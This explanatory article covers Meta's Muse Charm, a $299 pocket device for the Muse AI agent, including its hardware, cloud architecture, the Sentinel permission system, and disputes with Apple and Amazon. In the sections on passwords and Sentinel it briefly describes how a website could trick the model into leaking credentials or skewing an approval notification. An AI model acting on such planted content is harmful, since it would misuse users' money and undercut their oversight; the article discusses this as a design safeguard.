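# Meta's Muse Charm, a $299 device for its AI agent

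## The reported price and the product that followed

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device solely for talking to its AI agent, Muse. The Information reported on 19 November 2026, in *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business*, that the device would cost $300. Meta opened US orders on 1 December at $299, with 12 months of mobile data included.

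An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions towards a goal, such as booking or buying, as well as answer questions. If a user wants to fly to Rome, an agent can go beyond describing the flights by opening the airline's website, filling in the form and asking for permission to pay. Muse does this kind of work on the web and in the accounts that its user connects to it. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, gives examples that include sending an email, booking travel and getting a better price for a used car. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before a purchase. Most of what it does is free, and Meta sells subscriptions to people who want more.

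The agent runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and uses Muse Spark, which Meta described at the launch as its most capable model to date. The Charm connects users to that computer, so nearly everything it offers needs a network connection.

### Twelve weeks from agent to device

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the agent was first available in the US on iOS, Android and the web, with support for Meta's AI glasses to follow.

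Fifteen days later, on 23 September, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg showed the Charm at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference. *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain* (Fried, 2026) described a keychain-sized handheld that would be on sale by December. Zuckerberg said that, for people not wearing Meta's glasses, it would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and to show the agent what was going on around them. At the same event, Meta announced real-time voice conversations and live video chat for Muse, which a small device with cameras and no keyboard can use.

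Zuckerberg did not give a price. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Plans $300 Price for Muse Charm AI Device, The Information Reports* (2026), Reuters reported in September that the device would have a touchscreen of roughly 2 inches and built-in 5G, and would ship in December. The gadget site Notebookcheck compared its size to that of an AirPods case. At that stage Meta had also not confirmed the battery life or the countries of sale, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse Charm* (2026), which summarizes the Notebookcheck story. The price remained unknown for eight weeks, until The Information's report.

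Orders opened on 1 December. *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a story from that day by Juli Clover of MacRumors, which gave the price as $299 and the launch date as 3 December. Buyers had to order the device by asking Muse for it, according to the headline of *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026). The Charm reached physical shops on 3 December, when Meta announced in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) that people could buy it through Muse or at Meta Lab stores, the company's own retail outlets.

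### One source and a pun

The Information reported that Meta planned to charge $300 and offer subsidies to users. It described the device as a bet that the gadget would energise Meta's hardware business and draw people to the new assistant. Its source for the plan was one unnamed person "familiar with the matter".

Other outlets relayed further details within a day. Reuters, whose story ran in India as Deccan Chronicle's *Meta To Price Muse Charm AI Gadget At $300* (2026), reported that the data offer was up to 12 months of free 5G from Verizon, the US mobile carrier. TMTPost's *Meta拟推出Muse Charm，定价为300美元*, a brief Chinese-language item, added that the aim was to make Muse respond faster. All of this came from The Information's report, so repetition by other outlets did not make the $300 figure more reliable.

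Neither company confirmed the terms. Verizon did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Reuters quoted Meta as saying "we're charmed by the interest in our AI devices" and promising more to share soon. EconoTimes reports that spokesperson Tyler Yee gave the line to The Information. Meta may well have issued a single statement that Reuters and The Information both used. The statement doesn't deny the terms, but companies often decline to discuss a price before a launch, and a reader on 19 November could not have taken it as confirmation.

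### The terms Meta offered

Meta lists the Charm at $299 on its product page. The "$300" figure appears to be the same price rounded for a headline. The price covers only the device. Bundles with a case and strap will follow in early 2027, in five colours and at extra cost, according to KBY Technologies.

The reported carrier was also correct, and the reported length of free service was nearly so. The report said "up to 12 months", which would have let Meta give some buyers less, while the product page offers a full 12 months "at no charge". GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026) explains that Meta counts the 12 months from the day the owner activates the plan. Meta has not announced what the service will cost after that.

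The subsidies are harder to check because the word could mean just the free data, which Meta delivered, or a discount on the device as well. No discount turned up at launch; neither GeekRadar nor TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) mentions one in its coverage of the first orders. TMTPost lists the subsidies and the free 5G separately, which favours the second reading, though a short translated summary is weak evidence for what the source said. Meta could also still introduce a discount.

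We can learn little about the source from the timing, because Meta itself had given the December date in September. It opened orders on December 1. On the day of the leak, EconoTimes still reported that Meta had announced no exact release date.

Meta makes a different argument on its product page, "Leave your phone behind", but it is compatible with the claim that free 5G would speed up Muse's replies. According to GeekRadar, the Charm tries Wi-Fi first, then its own Verizon connection, and then a paired phone over Bluetooth. An owner out of Wi-Fi range with no mobile plan would have to send every request through the phone. A reviewer could measure whether that is noticeably slower.

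The single source was therefore accurate on the terms that matter most to a buyer. The source evidently knew Meta's launch plans, which also makes the account of the company's motives more believable. The source's accuracy is not evidence that the bet will succeed, because that depends on sales, which nobody could have known in November.

### The hardware

Telecompaper's *Meta launches Muse Charm AI dongle in US with Verizon* describes the Charm as a small rounded square for a pocket or a chain. Meta lists the battery life and radios on its product page. The screen size and camera resolutions below come from Meta's 3 December announcement, as KBY Technologies reports it, and the dust and water rating comes from TechSpot.

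| Part | Specification | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2-inch OLED touchscreen | KBY Technologies, TechSpot |
| Controls | Button on the side, fingerprint sensor | TechSpot |
| Front camera | 5 megapixels | KBY Technologies |
| Rear camera | 9 megapixels | KBY Technologies |
| Sound | Microphones and speakers | TechSpot |
| Battery | Up to 24 hours on a charge | Meta |
| Dust and water | IP54 | TechSpot |
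| Radios | 5G through Verizon, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth | Meta |

The press coverage matches Meta's product page on the price, radios and battery figure. The screen matches what Reuters reported in September, so Meta seems to have settled the basic design by then.

OLED is a type of display in which each pixel produces its own light. Pictures on Meta's product page show the Charm's screen with a weather forecast, live meeting notes and an offer to book a cheaper flight. TechSpot's description of the screen as "mainly" displaying the Muse character, a customisable mascot, is therefore more accurate than KBY Technologies' description of it as given over entirely to the character. Users still give instructions mainly by voice, as reported in the MacRumors story that Tsai quotes.

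Pressing the button wakes the agent, and the fingerprint sensor checks who is holding the device. TechSpot lists them as separate features and does not say whether they are in the same place on the case.

Meta's battery life figure of "up to 24 hours" is a maximum. KBY Technologies reports that Meta's announcement says the result depends on settings and use. Asking occasional questions and recording meetings over 5G would presumably drain the battery at very different rates, and buyers can't tell from the figure alone which kind of use Meta had in mind.

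IP54 is a rating on an international scale for how well a casing keeps out dust and water. The 5 means the casing protects against dust but isn't completely sealed against it, and the 4 means it protects against water splashing from any direction. A device that may hang from a bag is more likely to be rained on than submerged, and TechSpot says the rating covers light rain and spills but not submersion.

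The Charm's 5G radio carries only data. GeekRadar reports that the Verizon service doesn't include ordinary calls, text messages or emergency calling.

### Who can buy one

Meta sells the Charm to adults in the United States. KBY Technologies, working from Meta's announcement, reports that the minimum age is 18 and that the device is available "while supplies last". The number of devices Meta has made is unknown.

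Meta's Muse agent had reached the UK by 24 November, but the company gave no UK date for the Charm. KBY Technologies advises British readers against importing one because the included mobile service works only in parts of the US, so the device would have to rely on Wi-Fi. The connection order that GeekRadar describes suggests that it could also use a paired phone, though carrying a phone removes much of the reason for owning the device.

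At launch, even Americans could not buy the Charm on Meta's website. The product page had a "Notify me" button instead of a checkout, so buyers had to use the Muse app or go to a Meta Lab store. Setting up the Charm also requires an iPhone or Android phone, a Wi-Fi network and a Meta account. After setup, the owner can leave the phone at home.

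## How a button press becomes a finished task

A picture from Meta shows the Charm offering to book a cheaper flight to Rome. Most of the process behind such an offer happens outside the device. Suppose the owner had pressed the button a week earlier and asked Muse to look out for a lower fare. The Charm would have picked up the request and passed it on, and a computer in Meta's cloud would have watched the price. Before that computer could buy a ticket, separate software would have checked whether the owner had agreed to the purchase.

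### Setup in two apps

The Charm won't work until its owner has completed setup in two phone apps. Both use the same Meta account, according to GeekRadar, which cites Meta's help pages. In the Meta AI app, the owner pairs the Charm with the phone over Bluetooth, picks a Wi-Fi network and manages the device's settings. In the Muse app, the owner sets the agent's preferences and connects the outside accounts the agent will use.

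A buyer who ordered the Charm by asking Muse for it already has the second app and may have been using the agent for weeks. Someone who buys one in a Meta Lab store and has never tried Muse has more to set up, because a new agent has no connected accounts. It can search the open web, but it can't check a calendar for free weekends or find last year's booking in an inbox. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps among the services Muse needs for its work. The user chooses which to connect and can disconnect any of them later.

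Setup also requires Wi-Fi, even for an owner who plans to use mostly mobile data. GeekRadar warns that this matters to anyone who hopes to take the Charm on a trip straight out of the box. To use the Verizon service, the owner also needs to set up a carrier account in the Meta AI app by 31 December 2027. Without this account, the Charm still works over Wi-Fi or through the phone.

### From the button to Meta's cloud

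Pressing the button starts a conversation with Muse. Skimwire's *Meta Muse Charm: $299 Price, Release Date, Verizon Plan* (2026) calls it a "fingerprint button", which suggests that the sensor is in the button, though TechSpot didn't specify this. Meta says that the fingerprint data stays on the device. According to Skimwire, Meta also told CNBC that the microphone and cameras turn on only when the user activates them, so the Charm shouldn't pick up what people said before the user pressed the button.

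The device then sends the request to the cloud over Wi-Fi if possible, otherwise over Verizon's network, and as a last resort through a paired phone that is nearby and online. The phone would therefore matter mainly where its own carrier has coverage and Verizon doesn't. Owners can also pair headphones to hear Muse in private.

Trying Wi-Fi first saves mobile data. That could matter to a heavy user, because GeekRadar reports that Verizon speeds may fall after a monthly threshold. Meta's published terms don't specify the threshold.

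Muse opens an airline's website from its own computer in the cloud, using that computer's internet connection. A weak signal on the street would therefore slow down the user's conversation with Muse but not the search for flights. Muse keeps working after a user closes the phone app, so it presumably also keeps working if the Charm loses its connection once the request has arrived. The user would then get the result when the Charm reconnects.

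It is undocumented whether the Charm turns speech into text itself or sends the audio to Meta's servers for processing. The live video chat that Meta announced in September has to send pictures to the cloud, so it seems likely that the Charm sends audio as well. GeekRadar also doesn't describe what happens to a request made without a connection. The Charm might save it and send it later, or the owner might have to ask again.

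### One computer for each user

The request goes to the user's Muse Secure VM, a virtual machine that Meta gives each Muse user. A virtual machine is a computer made of software. One physical server can run many at once, each with its own files and programs. The user's VM holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for any connected service, and Meta says that nobody else's agent can reach it. Users can also talk to Muse in the phone app, on the web and in WhatsApp, so an owner should be able to start a task on the Charm and continue it on a larger screen.

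The virtual machine has its own browser, and Axios reports that the user can see it. The browser lets Muse use websites built for people, so an airline, for example, doesn't have to write special software for the agent. Muse opens the same page as a human customer and fills in the same form.

The airline could still object to customers who use AI agents. Axios gives the example of Resy, a restaurant-booking service that has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A request can therefore fail even when the Charm and Muse work properly.

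Muse Spark, the model, works out what to do on each page, but a language model can't click on anything by itself. In agents of this kind, a program called the harness gives the model the request and the contents of the page, carries out the step the model proposes, and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs the user. For the Rome flight, the agent might enter the dates in one cycle and read the fares in the next.

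Users can inspect some of this. *What is Meta Muse?*, an explainer on the blog of the software vendor eesel AI, quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who had found Muse's system files in its ordinary interface, including the harness files and the agent's written instructions, AGENTS.md. The commenter, who was "not a fan of Meta in any way", found the system "impressively transparent". This is one person's impression, but anyone with a Muse account could look for the same files.

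Meta's launch announcement calls the model Muse Spark but gives no version number. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that version 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before Muse, so it is the model most likely to have powered Muse at launch. Meta said this version was significantly better at coding and at agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, told Axios that the update was a step toward personal agents. The version that a Charm uses in December is undocumented. Because the model runs in the cloud, Meta can replace it without the owner updating the device.

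Muse also uses what it has learned about the user. In one of Meta's examples, a user has saved a recipe video on Instagram and is planning a dinner party. Muse turns the video into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions, which the user might have mentioned only once, before it sends the invitations. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things, such as a dietary restriction that no longer applies.

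The fare to Rome may not fall for days, so the agent has to keep checking it without a new request. Meta's announcement doesn't give the interval between checks. Muse can also make unprompted suggestions. Another of Meta's product pictures shows a reminder on the Charm's screen to leave for a friend's 30th birthday and bring the cake. In such cases the process begins in the cloud, and the owner presses the button only to reply, if at all.

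### Passwords and card details

To book the flight, Muse may have to sign in to the airline's website and pay. Meta keeps credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, because a language model can repeat whatever it has read, including to a website that tricks it into doing so. This protection covers passwords that users type into the agent's browser. At launch, Meta also promised to support the password manager 1Password, so that Muse could use logins people had already saved.

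SiliconANGLE quotes Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, as saying the harness runs in "its own isolated cell" and "doesn't see real credentials". The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* also describes the working agent as separate from the credential store. Both accounts depend on what Meta says about its own system. There is no documentation of how the real password gets into the airline's login box without passing through the model.

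Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link keeps the user's real card number and creates another that works only once, which Muse uses to pay the airline. If hackers later steal the airline's customer records, the card number in them will be useless.

Meta says Link also offers free coverage for lost or damaged items, price drops, returns without a fee, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. It says Muse is the first AI agent to have this coverage. Shop Pay, another checkout service, was due to follow.

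Hiding the password and card number from the model stops it from leaking them. The model could still sign in and book the wrong flight, so Meta relies on a check of the action itself to prevent that.

### Sentinel and the user's permissions

Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but separately. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user to decide. Sheasha said that Muse can't override Sentinel.

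According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. Once the user had agreed to the flight search, Muse could presumably check the fare each day without asking again. The first time it tried to email a friend about the dates, the user would be asked to approve it.

It is less clear when Sentinel blocks an action without asking, and neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE gives an example. It probably does this when the user has already ruled the action out, such as sending a message from an account that Muse may only read.

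It is also unclear what kind of software Sentinel is. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that an AI model does some of the judging, but matching actions to policies sounds more like a set of fixed rules. Fixed rules would always give the same result for the same action. A model could handle unforeseen actions better, but its mistakes could be harder to predict.

The permissions first separate read access, which lets Muse see what is in an account, from write access, which lets it change something there or send something out. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, which would be enough to find an old booking reference.

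According to Axios, users can also set finer permissions within a service and limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. If so, the person going to Rome could let Muse read their calendar for a week and make one payment to one airline. Muse would need new permission to buy a second ticket. Time limits matter most for an agent that keeps working in the background, because a permission the user gave for one trip and forgot could otherwise still be in force months later.

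Meta designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions but carry out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving requests reflexively, which can undermine safety. Booking a flight, for example, might take dozens of clicks. If each one needed approval, the request to pay would look much like the others, and a tired user might approve it without thinking.

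The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on which actions Meta treats as sensitive. Meta names sending an email and making a purchase, and Skimwire adds publishing a post. The announcement doesn't include a full list, so it's unclear whether deleting a file or accepting a meeting would count. A user would want to know that before connecting a work account.

When Muse needs approval, Sentinel shows the user a notification, according to SiliconANGLE. Whether the model helps word the notification is undocumented. If it does, a website that misled the model could also influence the wording, and the user might approve a $900 payment thinking it was $90.

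There is no documentation of where a Charm owner gives that approval. The picture of the Rome offer shows that Muse can propose a purchase on the Charm's screen, but not whether a tap there is enough to complete it. GeekRadar does not describe any use of the fingerprint sensor to confirm a payment. A 2-inch screen has little room for an itinerary, a baggage allowance and a cancellation policy, so some owners may prefer to check the details on a phone.

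Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, which Meta calls an audit trail. The planned actions are more useful for preventing mistakes, because the user can object to a step before Muse takes it. Meta runs the machine Muse works on, and a later version, Muse Confidential VM, will be encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

### Buying a Charm by asking for one

Meta asked its first online customers to make a purchase that shows how these parts work together. Most of them didn't own a Charm yet, so they started the request in the Muse app on a phone.

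The buyer asks Muse for a Charm in ordinary words. Meta sells it only to adults in the United States, so the buyer's age and location have to be checked. The method is undocumented, but Muse could get both from the buyer's Meta account.

Muse then prepares the order. At an ordinary shop, it would open the website in its browser and work through the checkout. Meta's product page still had no checkout, so Muse must have reached Meta's ordering system by a route that the page didn't offer to the public and that is also undocumented. That route probably made the job easier, because Meta controlled both the agent and the shop. A successful order for a Charm is therefore weak evidence that Muse can complete an unfamiliar checkout.

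The next step is payment. GeekRadar reports that Engadget tried the process and had to set up a payment method during the purchase. GeekRadar doesn't name the payment service. Link is the most likely one, because it was the only one Meta described as ready when it launched Muse. But Meta was the seller and could have used its own service, Meta Pay. If the payment went through Link, the buyer gave the card details to Link, and Meta's shop received a number that would work only once.

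After setting up a card, the buyer still has to review and approve the order before a purchase is authorised. Sentinel should step in at this point, because Meta treats purchases as sensitive actions. The contents of the review are undocumented. A careful buyer would look for the delivery address and the total with sales tax, since $299 is the price before tax.

Once the buyer approves, Muse places the order, which should then appear in its audit trail. Skimwire reports that shipping and returns are free, and that Meta's product page gave no shipping date on 1 December. If the buyer paid with Link, its cover for lost or damaged items might also apply, but Meta limits some of Link's protections to eligible purchases, and whether a Charm qualifies is undocumented.

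## Meta's case for a device of its own

The Charm's first online buyers already had Muse, so Meta needed to give them a reason to spend $299 on another way to reach the same agent. Meta has mostly argued publicly that the device is convenient. The other argument is that Muse shouldn't have to depend on phones whose software Apple and Google control. Meta's executives have hinted at this, but most of the argument has come from commentators.

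### One press

Meta promises "One press. Then ask for anything" on its product page and says there are no apps to open. The Charm's owner presses a button and starts talking, while someone using Muse on a phone normally has to take the phone out, unlock it, find the app and wait for it to load.

This saves only a few seconds, but they matter more with an agent than with most apps. Someone who opens a news app may spend ten minutes reading. Asking Muse to book a dentist's appointment might take ten seconds, and the agent does the rest alone, so opening the app could take as long as making the request. If asking becomes easier, people may also hand over small jobs they would otherwise have forgotten before they got the phone out.

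Muse also has to reach its user, for instance to ask for approval or report that a fare has fallen. On a phone, its notifications arrive among messages and alerts from other apps, while the Charm shows only Muse's. In one of Meta's pictures, the Charm's screen shows a rainy weekend forecast and a suggestion to find something fun indoors, a message that would be easy to miss in a crowded list.

Zuckerberg's claim that the Charm is "by far the fastest way" to talk to Muse is plausible if the device is hanging from a bag strap or in the owner's hand. A Charm at the bottom of a bag could well be slower than a phone the owner is already using.

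He made an exception for people wearing Meta's glasses, who already have a device on when a question comes up. Muse wasn't yet on the glasses when he spoke, and Meta would say only that it would arrive "in the coming months" (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*).

### Apple's and Google's rules for apps

On a phone, Muse has to follow Apple's or Google's rules. Apple reviews every app before admitting it to the App Store, which in most countries is the only ordinary way to put an app on an iPhone. Through iOS, Apple also controls when an app may use the microphone, how long it may run in the background and what it may read from other apps. Google gives Android apps more freedom, and people can install them from outside its Play Store, but Google still designs the permissions and runs the store that most people use.

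Both companies also make assistants that compete with Muse, which they can build into the phone more deeply than Meta can build an app. This limits an agent more than a social network. Instagram can do its job while it is open on the screen, but Muse is more useful if it can listen, send notifications and act at any time.

Meta has fought Apple's rules for years. *Apple et Meta* (Laporte, 2026) recounts Meta's repeated attempts to break open the App Store, notably by lobbying the European Union. In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg complained that Apple had limited what Meta could build, and argued that Meta could make better products without those limits. He wrote the letter more than two years before the Charm, to explain why Meta released AI models openly, but the same reasoning applies to hardware.

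Meta's costliest lesson came in 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Before then, if someone saw an ad for shoes on Instagram and later bought them in the shop's app, an identifier on the phone let Meta connect the purchase to the ad, show the shop that the ad had worked, and learn what kind of person buys those shoes. Many users refused permission, and Meta lost much of that information about them.

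David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year. He had some incentive to blame Apple for slow growth, so the figure may be high. Still, a competitor had damaged Meta's main business by changing the software on phones that Meta's users already owned, and Meta could do little about it.

iPhone owners may see the episode differently, because Apple's rule gave them a choice about tracking. On the Charm, no outside company is in a position to impose such a rule on Meta.

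### A connection that bypasses the phone

The Charm has a new operating system designed for Muse, according to *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Meta's Superintelligence group developed the device with a new design lab under Alan Dye, who used to lead interface design at Apple. Meta can therefore decide what the button does, when the screen lights up and how Muse uses the cameras, without asking Apple or Google.

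The Charm's 5G connection lets it reach the internet without a phone. If it needed a phone, each request would pass through a companion app, and Apple could limit how long that app ran in the background. Meta would then still depend on Apple, even with its own operating system.

The technology columnist M.G. Siegler considers this one of the two most interesting things about the device, along with its reliance on voice. In *Third Time's a Muse Charm* (Siegler, 2026), he describes the Charm as Meta's first device since its 2013 Facebook phone that doesn't need to be tethered to an iPhone. This is slightly too strong, since Meta's Quest headsets can run on home Wi-Fi without a phone after setup. Mobile data matters for the Charm because people are meant to carry it outside.

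Siegler also compares the free year of data to Amazon's first Kindle, an e-reader that included a mobile connection so it would work straight out of the box. Owners could buy books from Amazon without a computer or phone. The comparison shows what Meta might gain, though the Charm doesn't quite work straight out of the box.

### What Meta says and what Siegler infers

Meta's slogan, "Leave your phone behind", offers buyers freedom from carrying a phone but doesn't mention freeing Meta from Apple. Executives have come closer to saying so in interviews. Analytics Insight's *Mystery AI Gadget?* quotes a podcast from earlier in the year in which Alexandr Wang said he expected people to want their agent on "a constellation of peripherals" and Meta to expand "beyond the phone". Alex Himel, who runs wearables at Meta, told Fried that AI would "enable the next big platform". The owner of that platform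 would set its rules, but neither man described the Charm as a way to bypass Apple.

Siegler concludes from Meta's history that Zuckerberg wants to own the AI models, the software and the devices of whatever comes next. Facebook's attempt at a phone, the HTC First, failed. The company then bought the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014 and, by his account, went on to spend more than $100 billion on virtual reality without displacing the iPhone. Its glasses sold better but still needed a phone. Meta also worked on a smartwatch, but he believes the company knew it could never match the Apple Watch while Apple controlled the iPhone.

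The history makes the motive believable. Siegler goes further, arguing that it "really doesn't matter" whether the Charm sells well, because it is an early signal of a larger plan. This argument is harder to accept, partly because poor sales could never be evidence against it. It also fits badly with the aims The Information reported in November, since a device that few people buy would not energise Meta's hardware business or draw people to Muse.

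### Other hardware for Muse

Meta wants to put Muse on more than one device. In a Bloomberg podcast with Mark Gurman, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said, "It's Muse at the center", with people using whichever device is convenient. *Meta Won't Rule Out a Phone-Like Device for Muse* (Faisal, 2026) lists the devices as the existing glasses, the Charm, a smartwatch reportedly delayed until 2027, and a smart display like Portal, Meta's earlier screen for video calls at home.

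Gurman also asked about a larger, rectangular device with a screen, and Bosworth replied, "I'd consider it." Horne (2026) reports in *Meta says Muse could expand to watches and a phone-like device* that Meta is returning to hardware projects it had shelved, and that Bosworth sees potential for Muse on watches and dedicated home devices. Levytam (2026) reports in *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* that Meta hasn't committed to launching the new devices in 2027, so the reported date for the watch isn't firm.

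Siegler is sure that a Muse phone will come eventually. "I'd consider it" is weak evidence for that, since an executive can say it about almost any product. Siegler argues more carefully that Meta doesn't have to build a direct iPhone rival. If people used glasses, a watch and a Charm for more of what they now do on a phone, the iPhone would matter less even to those who kept one. This is probably the best reply to complaints about what the Charm lacks, because it treats the device as one part of a set.

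A leaked memo, which The Decoder covered before the Charm's unveiling, suggests that Meta was also under financial pressure. In it, Himel proposed an AI pendant, more kinds of smart glasses and wearables for businesses. He wanted to stop heavy losses at Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, and get more people to use Meta's AI. Meta planned to test the pendant internally by spring 2027. The Charm was on sale months before that, so the pendant is either a separate product or an early version of the Charm that Meta finished ahead of schedule.

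The Charm also falls short of what Wang described in the podcast. He wanted devices that would "always be on" and see and hear what their owner does, but the Charm's microphone and cameras are normally off. Glasses suit Wang's idea better, which may be why Zuckerberg ranked them ahead of the Charm.

### How much Meta still needs Apple

The Charm is only partly independent of Apple and Google, because setup requires a phone and two apps that most people get from the companies' app stores. If Apple removed the Meta AI app, iPhone users who bought a Charm afterwards couldn't set it up. Existing owners could presumably keep talking to Muse over 5G, but might have trouble changing the device's settings. Apple has given no sign that it plans to remove the app.

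Google also controls whether Muse can connect to an owner's Google email and calendar, whichever device the owner speaks into. Meta depends on Verizon too, for the mobile connection, although a carrier has less reason than Apple to compete with an AI agent.

Meta's relations with Apple have meanwhile improved. *"Mommy and daddy" play nice* (Fried, 2026) describes a joint effort in October to bring an open-source Muse model to Apple's Mac computers. The model has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and runs on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. In *Apple and Meta team up to run Meta's 816B Muse model*, Rijo (2026) calls the project a truce after the tracking dispute and says Meta doesn't see what users type into the model. The project doesn't give the Muse agent any new powers on an iPhone.

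A Meta executive has hinted that Apple's change of leadership helped, according to AppleInsider's *Meta exec touts newfound Apple love-in amid AI tech power shift* (2026). Bosworth said Apple trails its competitors in data, computing power, talent and models, which could make it more open to outside partners, according to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation*. He still regards the two companies as rivals.

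If Bosworth is right, Meta has good reason to keep building its own devices during the truce. Apple could become less accommodating once its AI improves, and Meta would then benefit from having customers it can reach without an iPhone. This is an inference from his remarks, and the better relations could last.

### Amazon's block

Independence from the phone doesn't help when a website blocks the agent. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch, that Amazon had stopped Muse from shopping on Amazon.com. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. It had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely.

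Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message that "unauthorized AI" broke its Conditions of Use, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), which relied on screenshots from social media. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, the conditions require software that acts for people to identify itself in its user agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website it visits. They also forbid such software to imitate human behaviour or get around the tests that websites use to tell people from machines.

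This rule conflicts with one of Muse's main conveniences, its ability to use ordinary websites without the shop's help, because a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it. Whether Muse identified itself to Amazon before the block is undocumented. Amazon asked Meta to drop the site altogether, which suggests that identification alone might not have satisfied Amazon.

Amazon also has a commercial reason for the block. Companies pay it to place their products prominently in search results, and an agent choosing a kettle for its user may ignore those placements. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, close to a tenth of its revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon and Meta in Talks to Let Muse Shop Again*, which summarises a Fortune story. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's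 shopping agents too.

The block applies to Muse on every device, because the browser that visits Amazon runs in Meta's cloud, but it is a bigger nuisance on the Charm. When Muse can't buy something on Amazon, a phone user can order it in Amazon's own app, while a Charm owner who has left the phone at home has to wait or buy it elsewhere.

### Retail partners and talks with Amazon

On 23 September, three days after news of the block, Meta responded by announcing partnerships with other retailers, including Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair. They sell groceries, electronics, clothes, cosmetics and furniture, so a Muse user can buy much of what Amazon sells elsewhere. Fried observed that the growing list made Amazon's refusal stand out.

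A partnership gives Muse the retailer's permission to shop there, which its browser can't provide. A purchase is then less likely to fail due to the retailer's objection to agents. But Meta needs each retailer's consent, and a partner could presumably leave. The terms are also undocumented, so shoppers can't tell whether Muse has any reason to favour a partner over a cheaper shop.

Amazon may be softening its position. On 25 November, Fortune reported in Herrera (2026), *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, that the two companies were discussing an end to the block. According to Faisal, they had already held several rounds of talks, and the remaining issues were how Muse would present Amazon's search results and how advertising would work. Both issues directly affect Amazon's income, which suggests that the security concerns it originally cited were not the only obstacle.

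A deal would probably need approval from both Zuckerberg and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. It could also set a precedent for how large retailers treat other companies' agents, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse shopping bot could get Amazon access back* (2026). The companies had not reached an agreement when Fortune published its story. As a compromise, Muse could include some of Amazon's sponsored results. Shoppers on a laptop could see an advertisement's label and scroll past it, but on the Charm, Muse might read out only one or two products, so Meta would have to make clear which were sponsored.

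## The case that a phone or watch already does the job

People who order a Charm through the Muse app already have a device that can do most of what the Charm does. Muse runs in free apps on phones and watches, so sceptics argue that a $299 device has to offer something the apps lack.

Siegler makes this case most bluntly, finding the Charm uninteresting apart from its novelty "because everything it can do is better done elsewhere", whether on a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch. He adds that the watch looks quite like the Charm but is slimmer and more capable. This is a columnist's judgement, not the result of a test. Siegler still thinks the Charm matters as a sign of Meta's plans, but that is little reason to buy one this December.

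Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) is milder, calling the device an interesting experiment. It doubts that everyone needs separate hardware to talk to an assistant, since most of the features could also work on a smartphone, and it considers the built-in 5G the Charm's strongest advantage. If that is right, the Charm is worth buying mainly for the times when its owner doesn't have a phone.

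The phone app won over at least one hesitant reviewer before the Charm went on sale. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes himself as slow to warm to AI but recommends Muse as the place to start for people new to it. He liked that the app doesn't open on a blank page and that he didn't have to study how to word his requests. His review can't show what a Charm would have added, but he evidently didn't need one to enjoy the agent.

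### Gurman's week with a Charm

Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Bosworth, used a Charm for a week. He ordered food, booked a haircut, handled email and posted an Instagram Story with it. Each of these ordinary errands takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them would be annoying or embarrassing, so his week is useful evidence that people can get things done by talking to Muse through a very small device.

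Gurman's week with the Charm is weaker evidence that people need the device. Muse does its work in Meta's cloud, so it could presumably have booked the same haircut if he had asked in the phone app. The Charm might have led him to ask for more things, or to ask sooner, but a reviewer would need a second week with only the phone app to find out.

The Instagram Story is a partial exception, because a Story needs a picture or video and the Charm has cameras. But a phone has cameras too, and it can run Instagram's app to edit what they capture.

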